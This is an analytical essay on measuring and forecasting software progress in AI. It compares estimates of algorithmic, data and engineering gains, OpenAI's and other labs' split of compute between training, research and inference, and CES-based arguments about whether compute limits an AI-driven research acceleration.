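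A similar problem had already appeared in research on image classifiers. Hernandez and Brown measured progress by the compute needed to match AlexNet, a fairly easy target by later standards. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) showed that the measured rate depends heavily on the target. The compute needed to reach 60% accuracy, close to AlexNet's, halved every 7.7 months, or about three-fold progress a year. For 88% accuracy, near the best models of the time, it halved every 0.67 months, which would be about 250,000-fold a year if it continued. Older methods may need enormous amounts of compute to reach a difficult target, or may never reach it, so the first method that reaches it with little compute appears to be a huge advance.

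The relevant reference for forecasts of the next few years is a current model, because progress can be rapid relative to an LSTM even when there is none relative to the methods developers already use.

### When better software needs more compute

The formula A × T has no room for improvements of this kind, since it makes ten-fold better software worth the same at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with an extreme alternative:

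C = min(A, T) × T

In this version, better software helps only if there is enough compute to make use of it. The two formulas can agree about the past and disagree about the effect of a new method:

| Software (A) | Training compute (T) | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

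With compute fixed at 100, raising A from 100 to 1,000 multiplies capability by ten under the first formula and leaves it unchanged under the second. A forecaster who saw only the first and last rows could not tell which formula was right.

If the second formula is correct, the usual calculation also gives the wrong date for software progress. Between the second and third rows, capability rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000 while software stays the same. The software improvement came earlier, and more compute has only made it useful. But a forecaster who divides capability by compute gets 100 and then 1,000, and concludes that software has just improved tenfold.

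The choice of formula also affects whether forecasters can use scaling laws to estimate the effect of better software. If C = A × T, one percent better software raises capability as much as one percent more compute, so an experiment that varies only compute measures both effects. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this in their calculations, but warn that it would not hold if software progress depended on scale. Under the min formula, one percent more compute raises capability by about two percent in the second row of the table, while one percent better software has no effect.

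Real software probably lies between the two formulas. Gundlach and colleagues found that some improvements work equally well at every scale they tested. Even the Transformer's advantage grows gradually, without the sharp limit in the min formula.

### How strong is the evidence for scale dependence?

Cunningham and colleagues write that the experiments show "conclusively" that A × T is the wrong model. That claim is too strong, at least for the size of the effect. In a February 2026 newsletter essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, found the argument for scale dependence persuasive but not decisive. His reason was that the experiments stop about five orders of magnitude below the largest scale to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results.

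Small errors in the exponents have a large effect over such a distance. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured performance at 10^16 FLOP the same, the total for 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Their abstract for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference also gave a different estimate of 6,930-fold, about twice the latest figure. The share due to scale-dependent improvements has been more stable, and the two main ones accounted for most of the progress with all the exponents they tried.

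The statistical error in the exponents is tiny. A more serious concern is that the LSTMs may have been poorly tuned. Few researchers have tried to scale up LSTMs, whereas many have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might narrow the gap. Similarly, researchers long considered SGD much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

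Other studies give some independent support over a smaller range of compute. The 77-fold advantage at 2017 compute levels is close to the 60-fold that Ho and colleagues had attributed to the same change of design, although another study puts it at 20- to 50-fold. So it is reasonable to believe that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but much less reasonable to rely on the 3,360-fold total.

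The experiments also leave out much of what developers now do. Training data may explain a large part of the residual, but Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it and excluded the uncertain estimates for it from their total. They did not study post-training, the further training that teaches a finished language model to follow instructions or reason through problems. One estimate they cite is that early reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to about ten times the pretraining compute, though these models also cost much more to run. Capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, as Ho points out, and scale-dependent methods alone can't easily explain that.

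Cunningham and colleagues raise a different objection, which would apply even if every measurement were right. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because compute was growing. A company that expects a much larger compute budget next year has little reason to look for methods that help only at this year's scale, and no reason to look for ones that need a million times more compute. On this view, the past record partly reflects what researchers were looking for, and they might look for and find different methods if budgets stopped growing.

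Ho suspects that large gains at a fixed amount of compute are hard to find, since otherwise someone would have found them already. That argument is weaker if the best-funded researchers were not trying. But many academic researchers have small budgets and good reason to improve small models, and the gain at 10^16 FLOP was still only about 20-fold. The leading companies might do better if they had to, but past data cannot show this.

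### Why annual estimates disagree

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of software progress with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, or about three- or four-fold progress a year. Their agreement is weak evidence for any of them because they are estimates of different things. The first is Ho and colleagues' estimate for pretraining, the second is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the falling prices of open models after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware.

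Other estimates are much higher, and part of the reason is uncertainty about what compute contributes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the equation

capability = k × ln(T) + b

where k is the effect of compute and b is the quality of the software. Among the most capable models, b has risen by 0.297 a year. To convert this into a saving in compute, one divides by k, which averages 0.168, and takes the exponential, which gives about six-fold a year.

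The value of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with a single training recipe. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and an estimate of four-fold software progress a year. Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and an estimate of about 20-fold. A lower k raises the estimate for two reasons: it attributes more of the improvement to software, and it makes each point of improvement equivalent to more compute. The full range is 1- to 50-fold a year. Following the models with the best software at each date, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate to nine-fold. The paper acknowledges that all of these figures assume progress is independent of scale, because there are too few data to test this.

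Differences between laboratories can bias the estimates further. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) examines what happens when software quality correlates with compute among models from the same year. For example, suppose one laboratory uses four units of compute, and another uses one unit but has software twice as good. Their effective compute is four and two units. A forecaster who assumes that both have the same software would conclude that four times as much compute only doubles effective compute.

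The next year, both laboratories use four times as much compute and improve their software three-fold, so their effective compute rises 12-fold. The forecaster attributes a doubling to compute and the remaining six-fold gain to software. Since a doubling seems to require four times as much compute, a six-fold gain seems to require 6² = 36 times as much. The forecaster therefore estimates that software progress is 36-fold a year, although the true rate is three-fold.

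The bias can also go the other way. If the laboratory with software twice as good also uses four times more compute, the same method gives only about 1.3-fold a year.

Whitfill compares the effect of compute estimated from Ho and colleagues' data with experiments that keep the method fixed, and concludes that the estimated growth rate of software progress may be about nine times too high. Taken literally, this would reduce three-fold progress a year to about 13% a year. Whitfill presents the figure only as a first approximation, but Ho calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in an essay. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* largely avoids the problem by measuring the effect of compute within families of models that share a recipe, but its result then depends on three families from one company.

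The highest rates instead measure how quickly later developers can match a result that someone has already achieved. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, examines models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on a capability index, Scher found the models that had reached the score with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to estimate how fast that minimum fell. The median line gives 16-fold progress a year, and a weighted average gives 57-fold, which the title rounds up.

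Catching up is often easier than leading. A follower knows that the result is possible and can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. The first developer to reach a new level of capability has no such model to learn from.

The individual lines range from two-fold a year to about 30,000-fold. In the discussion below the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, one critic suspected that two models with unusually inefficient training, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, caused the high result. Without them, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other criticisms still stand. Developers may train newer models to do well on popular tests, and reasoning models need more compute when people use them, which training compute doesn't include. Taking other evidence into account, Scher forecast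 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold.

Ho's best guess in February 2026 was that software progress across all stages of training was ten-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. As a check, he compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that used about the same training compute but does far better on a general knowledge test. This comparison alone suggests two- to five-fold progress a year. Ho also noted that, at ten-fold a year, software would have improved about a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although their designs are fairly similar.

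| Estimate | Progress per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Pretraining at the compute frontier, relative to an LSTM, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | About 3-fold (95% interval 1.8 to 5.3) | Pretraining, 2012–2023, with equal software for all developers |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | Benchmark scores of the most capable models, mostly reflecting pretraining |
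| Ho's essay for Epoch AI | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) | A judgement covering all training, including post-training |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | The speed at which later models match earlier ones, 2023–2025 |

The intervals are also less certain than they look. When Ho recalculated the 2024 study's interval with updated data, it widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

The right rate therefore depends on the question. A forecast of how soon a smaller company could reproduce today's best model needs a catch-up rate, which is likely to be high. A forecast of how far the leading companies will advance needs a rate for the frontier and the compute growth that it assumes. Using a 60-fold catch-up rate for the second forecast would credit the leaders with savings that come partly from copying them.

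## Dividing software progress into algorithms, data and engineering

Any annual rate of software progress reflects very different kinds of work, from inventing new networks to paying doctors to write exam questions. If each kind of progress continues at its own pace, extrapolating the combined rate gives the same forecast as extrapolating each one separately. Dividing them matters when some reach a limit before others.

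### Five kinds of progress

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes sorts what people call "algorithmic progress" in language models into five kinds: core learning algorithms, methods for handling long texts, optimisation for particular hardware, better data, and changes that are hard to express as efficiency. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and he revised several of his guesses after readers objected.

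Core learning algorithms include the design of the network and the rule for adjusting its parameters. Byrnes thinks improvements to them, excluding the Transformer and the switch to Chinchilla scaling, have reduced the compute needed by less than ten-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He estimates up to three-fold from mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5-fold from five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and two-fold from changes outside their study, such as a newer adjustment rule called Muon. An earlier version of the essay put the total at three- to five-fold. These gains have no fixed limit, since someone may always find a better design. But Byrnes suspects that researchers soon get close to the best an approach allows, after which large gains would require a new approach.

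Long-context methods let a model take more text into account at once. Beyond a certain length, the original Transformer needs so much memory that the chips running it do almost no useful work. A 2019 variant needed far less memory but performed worse, and later variants recovered most of the lost quality. Recovering lost quality can't take these variants much beyond the original, but the texts they handle could keep getting longer. Byrnes considers these methods very important but found no estimate of how much they contribute.

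Hardware-specific optimisation, or engineering, makes the same training run faster or cheaper. FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out one of the Transformer's main calculations, sped up some training runs three-fold. Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits, so chips can process them faster. Byrnes guesses that such work might make a careless first implementation 20 times as efficient, and might still bring a three-fold gain many months later. These gains have a hard limit, because a chip can't run at more than 100% of its capacity and a number can't take up less than one bit. New chips create more room for optimisation, but the gains on each new setup are also limited.

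Whether gains from data can compound depends on where the data comes from. Filtering a fixed collection of text can bring only limited gains, but developers can keep adding new material for as long as they can find, make or buy it.

The last kind includes training on human feedback, long reasoning before an answer, and the ability to use images and tools. Byrnes doesn't think efficiency is a useful measure of these changes, so they have no growth rate to extrapolate. One reader replied that many of them save compute, since a small model trained with human feedback can match a larger one without it. That is true of tasks both models can do, but if no older model of any size could do a task, the improvement can't be expressed as a finite saving in compute.

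### The case for data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that much of the progress forecasters credit to algorithms comes from better data. Developers filter out poor web pages and use models to write examples of the tasks they care about. They also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions with worked answers. Other training data comes from environments, such as close copies of shopping websites, in which a model practises a task and receives a reward when it succeeds.

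Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025. Its design and training setup are practically identical to those of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, but it performs far better. Llama 2's training data was mostly ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3's also included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Qwen3's dataset was also larger and so took more compute to train on, which means the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the kind of data used. Millidge also cites the Phi models, a series of small models that improved substantially without more parameters or compute.

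Spending on data gives Millidge's case some indirect support. He puts the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, at around $1 billion each, and believes most of it comes from large AI developers. This shows that developers expect data to be valuable, but not how much of their progress it explains. Millidge calls his case "theoretically just vibes" because it rests on experience in the field rather than detailed measurements. He also accepts that some algorithmic advances mattered, above all reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and saw signs in 2025 that algorithms were contributing more.

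How much of software progress better data explains depends on what forecasters measure. Millidge defines high-quality data as data that resembles the tasks people want models to do or, more cynically, the tests. He expects that Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, which no important test covers. Ho and colleagues' estimate of three-fold progress a year uses loss on ordinary text, and Byrnes points out that better training data improves this measure only slightly. Millidge's argument is therefore a good explanation for rapid progress on benchmarks but a poor one for Ho and colleagues' estimate.

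Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, finds Millidge's argument plausible but doubts that it fits the estimates, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for example, leaves distilled models out of its main estimate, which is still six-fold a year. The exclusion is imperfect, because companies often don't disclose how they trained a model. Even a perfect exclusion would leave in the gains from filtering and from expert-written examples. Ho's objection is therefore stronger against distillation as the main cause of progress than against data in general.

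### The cost of the teacher

Distillation can make software appear to improve much faster than it does. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, and was trained with about 3% of BERT's training compute. A forecaster who compares the two training runs would find a roughly 33-fold gain.

Ho explains that such comparisons usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher. If BERT took 100 units, DistilBERT took another 3, so someone starting with neither model would need 103 units to produce the small one. A developer who already has the teacher does save compute, and the saving grows with the number of students. Training the teacher and ten students of the same size would take 130 units, or 13 per student. The same problem arises when a larger model generates synthetic data.

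One reader of Byrnes's essay argued that the invention of distillation brought a single improvement, after which small models advanced only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that this is enough for the cost of running a model of a given quality to keep falling. For example, a student might need 100 billion parameters to reach a certain score with an older teacher, but only 40 billion with a better one. He thinks this is the main reason that cost has fallen about three-fold a year. If so, the trend depends on larger companies continuing to train better teachers, and a forecaster who extends it as an independent software trend would miss that dependence.

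### A rough account of nanochat

The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy wrote nanochat, a small open-source program for training language models. In 2019, OpenAI needed 168 hours on 32 chips to train GPT-2, which cost about $43,000. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy reports that nanochat can train a model with a higher average score than GPT-2 across 22 tests in about three hours, for $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

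Karpathy's own write-up, *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data, but doesn't divide the gain among them. Byrnes suggests the following division:

| Source of the gain | Over seven years | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computation from better hardware | 6-fold | 1.29-fold |
| Core learning algorithms | 5-fold | 1.26-fold |
| Optimisation | 2.5-fold | 1.14-fold |
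| Better data | 8-fold | 1.35-fold |
| All together | 600-fold | 2.49-fold |

Only the hardware factor is well supported. It rests on Epoch AI's estimate that a dollar buys about 30% more computation each year. The other three are guesses that bring the product of all four to 600, and ten-fold for algorithms and four-fold for data would fit just as well. Byrnes gives data a large share because GPT-2 learned from pages linked on Reddit, whereas nanochat learned from web pages selected for their educational value, which should help it on tests of reasoning and knowledge. The factors may also overlap, as the gains in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments did.

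Later changes to nanochat give some evidence about the split. The project's *Leaderboard* and its nanochat results table record how long training took after each change:

| Main change in early 2026 | Training time before | Training time after |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with 8-bit numbers | 3.04 hours | 2.91 hours |
| More text processed in each training step | 2.91 hours | 2.76 hours |
| A different dataset, ClimbMix | 2.76 hours | 2.02 hours |
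| Changes found by an automated research program | 2.02 hours | 1.80 hours |

The new dataset accounts for about 60% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Karpathy had already tried several other datasets without success. The comparison is inexact because some steps also changed the model's size or the length of training. The test score is also noisy. In seven runs with the new dataset and identical settings, three scored below GPT-2, although the average was above it. These results show that data can matter a great deal in a small model. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment by Dwarkesh Podcast, found the same, attributing a 12-fold gain to data and a 3.7-fold gain to model design between 2019 and 2025.

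Suppose Byrnes's factors are right and a forecaster wants to know how much further the cost of matching GPT-2 will fall. Extending the four trends separately gives another 600-fold drop over seven years, the same as extending the combined trend. The forecast changes only if one of the four trends reaches a limit.

Optimisation will probably reach its limit first. Engineers measure part of it by chip utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. One reader of Byrnes's essay, with help from a language model, collected utilisation figures for five projects from 2019 to 2025, which range from 30% to 55%. If utilisation is 40% today, repeating the past 2.5-fold gain through utilisation alone would raise it to 100%, and repeating it again would require an impossible 250%. Lower-precision arithmetic could add further gains, but those are limited too.

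The next table assumes that engineers can still gain 1.5-fold by raising utilisation from 40% to 60%, and that they do so within seven years. It also shows what happens if data stops improving.

| Assumption | Fall in cost after 7 years | Fall in cost after 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| All four trends continue | 600-fold | 360,000-fold |
| Optimisation gains only another 1.5-fold | 360-fold | 86,400-fold |
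| The same, and data stops improving after 7 years | 360-fold | 10,800-fold |
| The same, but data stops improving now | 45-fold | 1,350-fold |

The ceiling on optimisation lowers the 14-year forecast by a factor of about four. If data progress also stopped immediately, the forecast would fall by a further factor of 64. The forecast therefore depends much more on whether data can keep improving than on where the ceiling on optimisation lies, and the eight-fold data factor is a guess.

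### Counting engineering twice

The 600-fold fall is in cost, while forecasts of effective compute start from the number of operations. Optimisation that raises utilisation lets the same chips perform more operations per hour, but doesn't reduce the number a training run needs. A forecaster who multiplies compute by software progress can therefore easily count the gain twice.

Byrnes gives an example in which a company buys more chips. Utilisation falls from 60% to 40%, because a larger cluster has more trouble moving data between its chips, and engineers then restore it to 60%. If the company has doubled its chips from 1,000 to 2,000, the accounts look like this:

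| Stage | Chips | Utilisation | Equivalent chips at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| After the purchase | 2,000 | 40% | 800 |
| After the engineers' work | 2,000 | 60% | 1,200 |

The company can now perform twice as many operations as before. Raising utilisation from 40% to 60% is a 1.5-fold improvement, and someone inside the company might reasonably call it software progress. A forecaster who multiplies this by the doubling in chips gets three-fold growth. If the company repeated the cycle every year, the forecaster would predict 27-fold growth over three years, but the true figure would be eight-fold.

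Without the engineers' work, the purchase would have raised useful computing power by only a third. A forecaster can count that work as a 1.5-fold software gain, provided that the compute factor also includes the earlier fall in utilisation, which gives 2 × (40% ÷ 60%) × 1.5 = 2. It is simpler to count the operations that the chips actually perform, because the whole effect then falls under training compute and there is nothing to add under software.

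New chips can cause the same error. If a company's new chips process 8-bit numbers faster than its old ones, engineers may have to adapt the training method before the company can benefit. Byrnes imagines that this adaptation cuts costs by a factor of 1.3. A forecaster who uses the new chips' higher peak speed has already counted that gain as hardware progress, and would count it twice by adding it to software progress. One step in nanochat's record depended on both hardware and software, since switching to 8-bit arithmetic sped up training only on chips that support it.

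Byrnes suspects that double counting explains part of Dario Amodei's guess that software improves about four-fold a year. Amodei counts running a model more efficiently on its hardware as part of that improvement. Four-fold progress each year for seven years would amount to about 16,000-fold. Some readers replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, not the average over seven years. Nobody outside Anthropic can check what the estimate includes, so double counting is only a plausible explanation.

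### Data as an input of its own

With engineering counted under training compute, the formula for effective compute becomes

effective compute = training compute × algorithm factor × data factor

The data factor covers only data quality, because the amount of data is already part of training compute. Measuring data quality without circularity requires separate evidence, such as a comparison of the same model trained on old and new data.

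Some improvements don't fit neatly under either algorithms or data. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, produced its own training data by playing against itself. One reader of Byrnes's essay counts such data as algorithmic progress because a better algorithm created it. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems needs both a training method and a supply of problems. If neither is useful alone but together they bring a ten-fold gain, whichever arrives later will appear to have caused all of it. A forecaster can still treat the pair as one factor, but there is no correct way to say how much of the gain came from data.

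Developers can run out of data, but they can reuse a good algorithm indefinitely. Most of the public datasets in the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment were selected from the same collection of web pages, and Dwarkesh Podcast notes that developers can improve a fixed collection only so far. This limit can lower a forecast substantially within a few years. Suppose that the three-fold annual software progress in the twelve-fold forecast described earlier combines a two-fold gain from data with a 1.5-fold gain from algorithms. If data stops improving after the first year, effective compute grows 432-fold over three years (64 × 1.5³ × 2) instead of 1,728-fold. Synthetic data might postpone the limit, but the experiment did not test this.

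Companies can also buy better data, which ties progress to their budgets. Ho writes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data-related costs, including training environments. Millidge thinks it plausible that spending on data labelling is growing three- to four-fold a year, though he says he lacks the figures to confirm it. At three-fold a year, a budget of $1 billion would become $27 billion in three years. Further gains may also become more expensive, because examples written by lawyers mostly improve a model's legal work, while a better rule for adjusting parameters can help with every subject. Millidge expects it would be extremely expensive and slow to cover every human skill this way, and the need for so much expert material has made him expect human-level AI somewhat later.

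A company can keep its data private, which may be one reason why software differs so much between companies. According to a reader of Byrnes's essay, DeepMind's Gopher from 2021 matched two groups of models from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with about a tenth of their compute. Judged by these models alone, software became less efficient between 2021 and 2023. Byrnes suggests that data could explain the difference, because Gopher's training collection contained about 20 times as much text from books, presumably from Google's scans. He adds that DeepMind may also have had better methods or settings.

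A competitor that can use a finished model can train on its answers, and so get some of the benefit of the developer's private data without seeing it. This helps smaller developers catch up, but it doesn't improve the best model. A forecast for the whole industry therefore needs to distinguish new data from data copied from a stronger model's answers.

Copying and synthetic data also turn compute into data. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, attributes most of the recent improvement to more and better data and to the growing compute used to develop it. If a company runs a large model for months to write training examples for the next one, that work usually isn't counted in the new model's training compute. A forecaster who leaves it out will see the data improve but not the compute behind it, and may expect the improvement to continue even if the company can no longer afford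 that compute.

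## Dividing the compute and labour used in AI research

Developers find better algorithms and data through research, which also needs compute and labour. Training compute, the input in the formula for effective compute, covers only the runs that produce released models. Developers also use compute to run experiments, to run AI models that help with research, and to serve customers. Forecasting the pace of research requires knowing how much compute goes to each use and how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute.

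### Where the compute goes

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024. The press reported that the company's costs were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI's accounts spread the research cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which would mean OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. Since nobody outside the company knows how it separates research from training, Epoch AI combined the two as research and development (R&D). It then estimated the cost of the final training runs from details such as their size and length.

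| Use of compute | Spending in 2024 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Other R&D | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Inference, mainly for customers | $1.8 billion | 26% |

Final runs therefore took about 10% of R&D compute. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. The cost of the final runs is uncertain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI's estimates range from 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, from 90 to 165 days, and from $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low figures give about $130 million and the high ones about $1.2 billion, though the three estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Even if the final runs had cost twice as much as Epoch AI thinks, they would have taken only about a fifth of R&D compute.

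*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) applies a similar method to two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public. Final runs took 12.3% of the $216 million Z.ai spent and 22.6% of the $141 million MiniMax spent. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, Hailuo 02, and would be at least 12.2% without the Hailuo models. Companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works, so final runs should take a larger share of their compute. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to test it.

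Inference for research has grown quickly from a small base. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not give the starting share, but it can't have been above 1%, since the final share can't be above 100%. If it started at 0.01%, coding inference took 1% of research compute in July 2026, and if it started at 0.1%, it took 10%. Another 100-fold increase would use all the research compute in the first case and is impossible in the second. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that once AI does much of the research, a leading company will use 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% for synthetic data and only 5–10% for running the AI researchers.

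Running models for customers (inference) also competes with research for compute. OpenAI's total capacity grew more than four-fold in 2025, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. But inference took about half of that capacity, compared with roughly a quarter of compute spending in 2024. These rough shares imply that R&D compute grew only about three-fold, so a forecaster who used total compute would overstate the growth. Forecasters can't make this correction with many published figures. For example, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, but this total includes both training and inference.

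A single figure for compute is safer if laboratories can move chips between uses, as Hicks's condition requires. Events at OpenAI in August 2026 suggest that they can, at least within research. After the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Moving chips from customers to research may be harder. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out that when a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft hosts a developer's model for its own customers, the developer may have no control over the chips that run it.

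### A ceiling on the speed of research

If AI models take over research while the supply of chips stays the same, research labour could grow enormously and compute hardly at all. Some forecasters expect this to start a self-sustaining acceleration, or "intelligence explosion", in which AI progress speeds up although human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines the objection that a shortage of compute would stop it. The objection relies on the CES function:

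speed = [α × E^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here speed is the pace of software progress, E is experimental compute and L is research labour. All three are relative to today, so each starts at 1. The weight α, between 0 and 1, shows how much compute matters today. The exponent ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). A negative ρ makes compute and labour complements. As ρ approaches zero, the elasticity approaches 1 and the formula becomes a Cobb-Douglas function.

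Suppose that the weights are equal and the exponent is −0.2, for an elasticity of 0.83. With compute fixed at 1, the formula becomes

speed = [0.5 + 0.5 × L^(−0.2)]^(−5)

As labour grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, but the sum in brackets never falls below 0.5. Even an unlimited number of AI researchers would therefore speed up research by a factor of at most 0.5^(−5), which is 32.

| Labour, relative to today | Speed if ρ = −0.4 | Speed if ρ = −0.2 | Speed if ρ = 0 |
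|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

Davidson responds to an Epoch AI article that cited a study of American manufacturing, which implies an exponent of about −0.4. The article concluded that compute would soon stop any acceleration driven by software alone. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of the exponent range from −1.2 to −0.15, which correspond to ceilings of roughly 2 to 100.

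The ceiling also depends on the weights, which Davidson considers less important and keeps equal. With an exponent of −0.2, the ceiling would be 412 if compute had a weight of 0.3, and 6 if it had a weight of 0.7. In a laboratory that minimises its costs, compute's weight equals its present share of research costs. Outsiders seldom know that share. Epoch AI, for instance, could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.

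### The case for a higher ceiling

Davidson thinks the exponent for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. Economists often estimate the exponent from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about two-fold. Over that range, it is hard to tell the three exponents in the table apart. The first row shows that doubling labour raises output by 38% to 41% under all of them, although their ceilings range from 5.7 to infinity. This is a good reason to distrust a precise ceiling taken from manufacturing, but it is not evidence that the true ceiling is high.

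Estimates over longer periods give exponents closer to zero. Davidson cites the economist Charles Jones, whose explanation is that a firm with many new workers is short of equipment at first but later finds methods that suit its new mix of inputs. AI systems that do research and think quickly might find such methods in days or weeks. A sceptic could answer that machine learning researchers find out which methods work by running experiments, so a shortage of compute would also slow the search for methods that need less compute.

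Davidson also finds a ceiling below ten-fold implausible, and one below 30-fold somewhat implausible, because AI researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, run smaller ones and optimise every part of the software. Developers would need only one route to progress that avoids large experiments, a possibility the CES function leaves out because it treats compute as essential to all progress. But the argument depends on guesses about the total size of these savings, which the two sides dispute. Davidson accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low ceiling.

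His more basic objection to fixing compute is that research needs experiments, and better software lets a laboratory run more of them on the same chips. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that level. Labour and experiments can then both grow while the supply of chips stays fixed. Whitfill noted in an online comment that if each could grow explosively, an explosion would follow whether they were complements or substitutes.

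The usual reply is that researchers need near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to the largest training runs. Better software doesn't allow more of these experiments, because the largest runs use the same software and most of the available compute. Davidson answers that small experiments may be enough, and that if the reply were right, software progress should have slowed over the past decade. Training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute during that time, so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible, yet software progress did not slow down.

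Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the measured progress depended on growing training compute. If so, both answers are weaker, because software could have kept improving even if researchers were finding fewer new methods. Researchers running small experiments may also miss a method that is useful only in large runs.

In the table, a 1,000-fold increase in labour gives a speed of 10 with an exponent of −0.2 and 32 with an exponent of 0, although Davidson says the difference between these exponents matters little in the early stages, when labour has grown 10- to 1,000-fold. He tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that developers could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

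### Two answers from one dataset

Whether compute and labour are complements in AI research is partly an empirical question. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between them using data on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data contain 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year.

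Their method relies on how laboratories respond to prices. If compute becomes cheaper relative to wages and laboratories respond by using much more compute per employee, the two inputs are good substitutes. For a laboratory that minimises its costs, the CES function implies

ln(E ÷ H) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + constant

where H is the number of employees, w is the wage, r is the price of a unit of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did no research before 2025, so H is all of research labour. They estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. When wages double relative to the price of compute, laboratories would thus use about six times as much compute per employee.

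Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments:

N = x × E ÷ T

Here T is training compute, and x allows for experiments smaller than the final run. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are informative enough, x is 1,000. The equation to estimate becomes

ln(E ÷ H) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + (1 − σ) × ln T + constant

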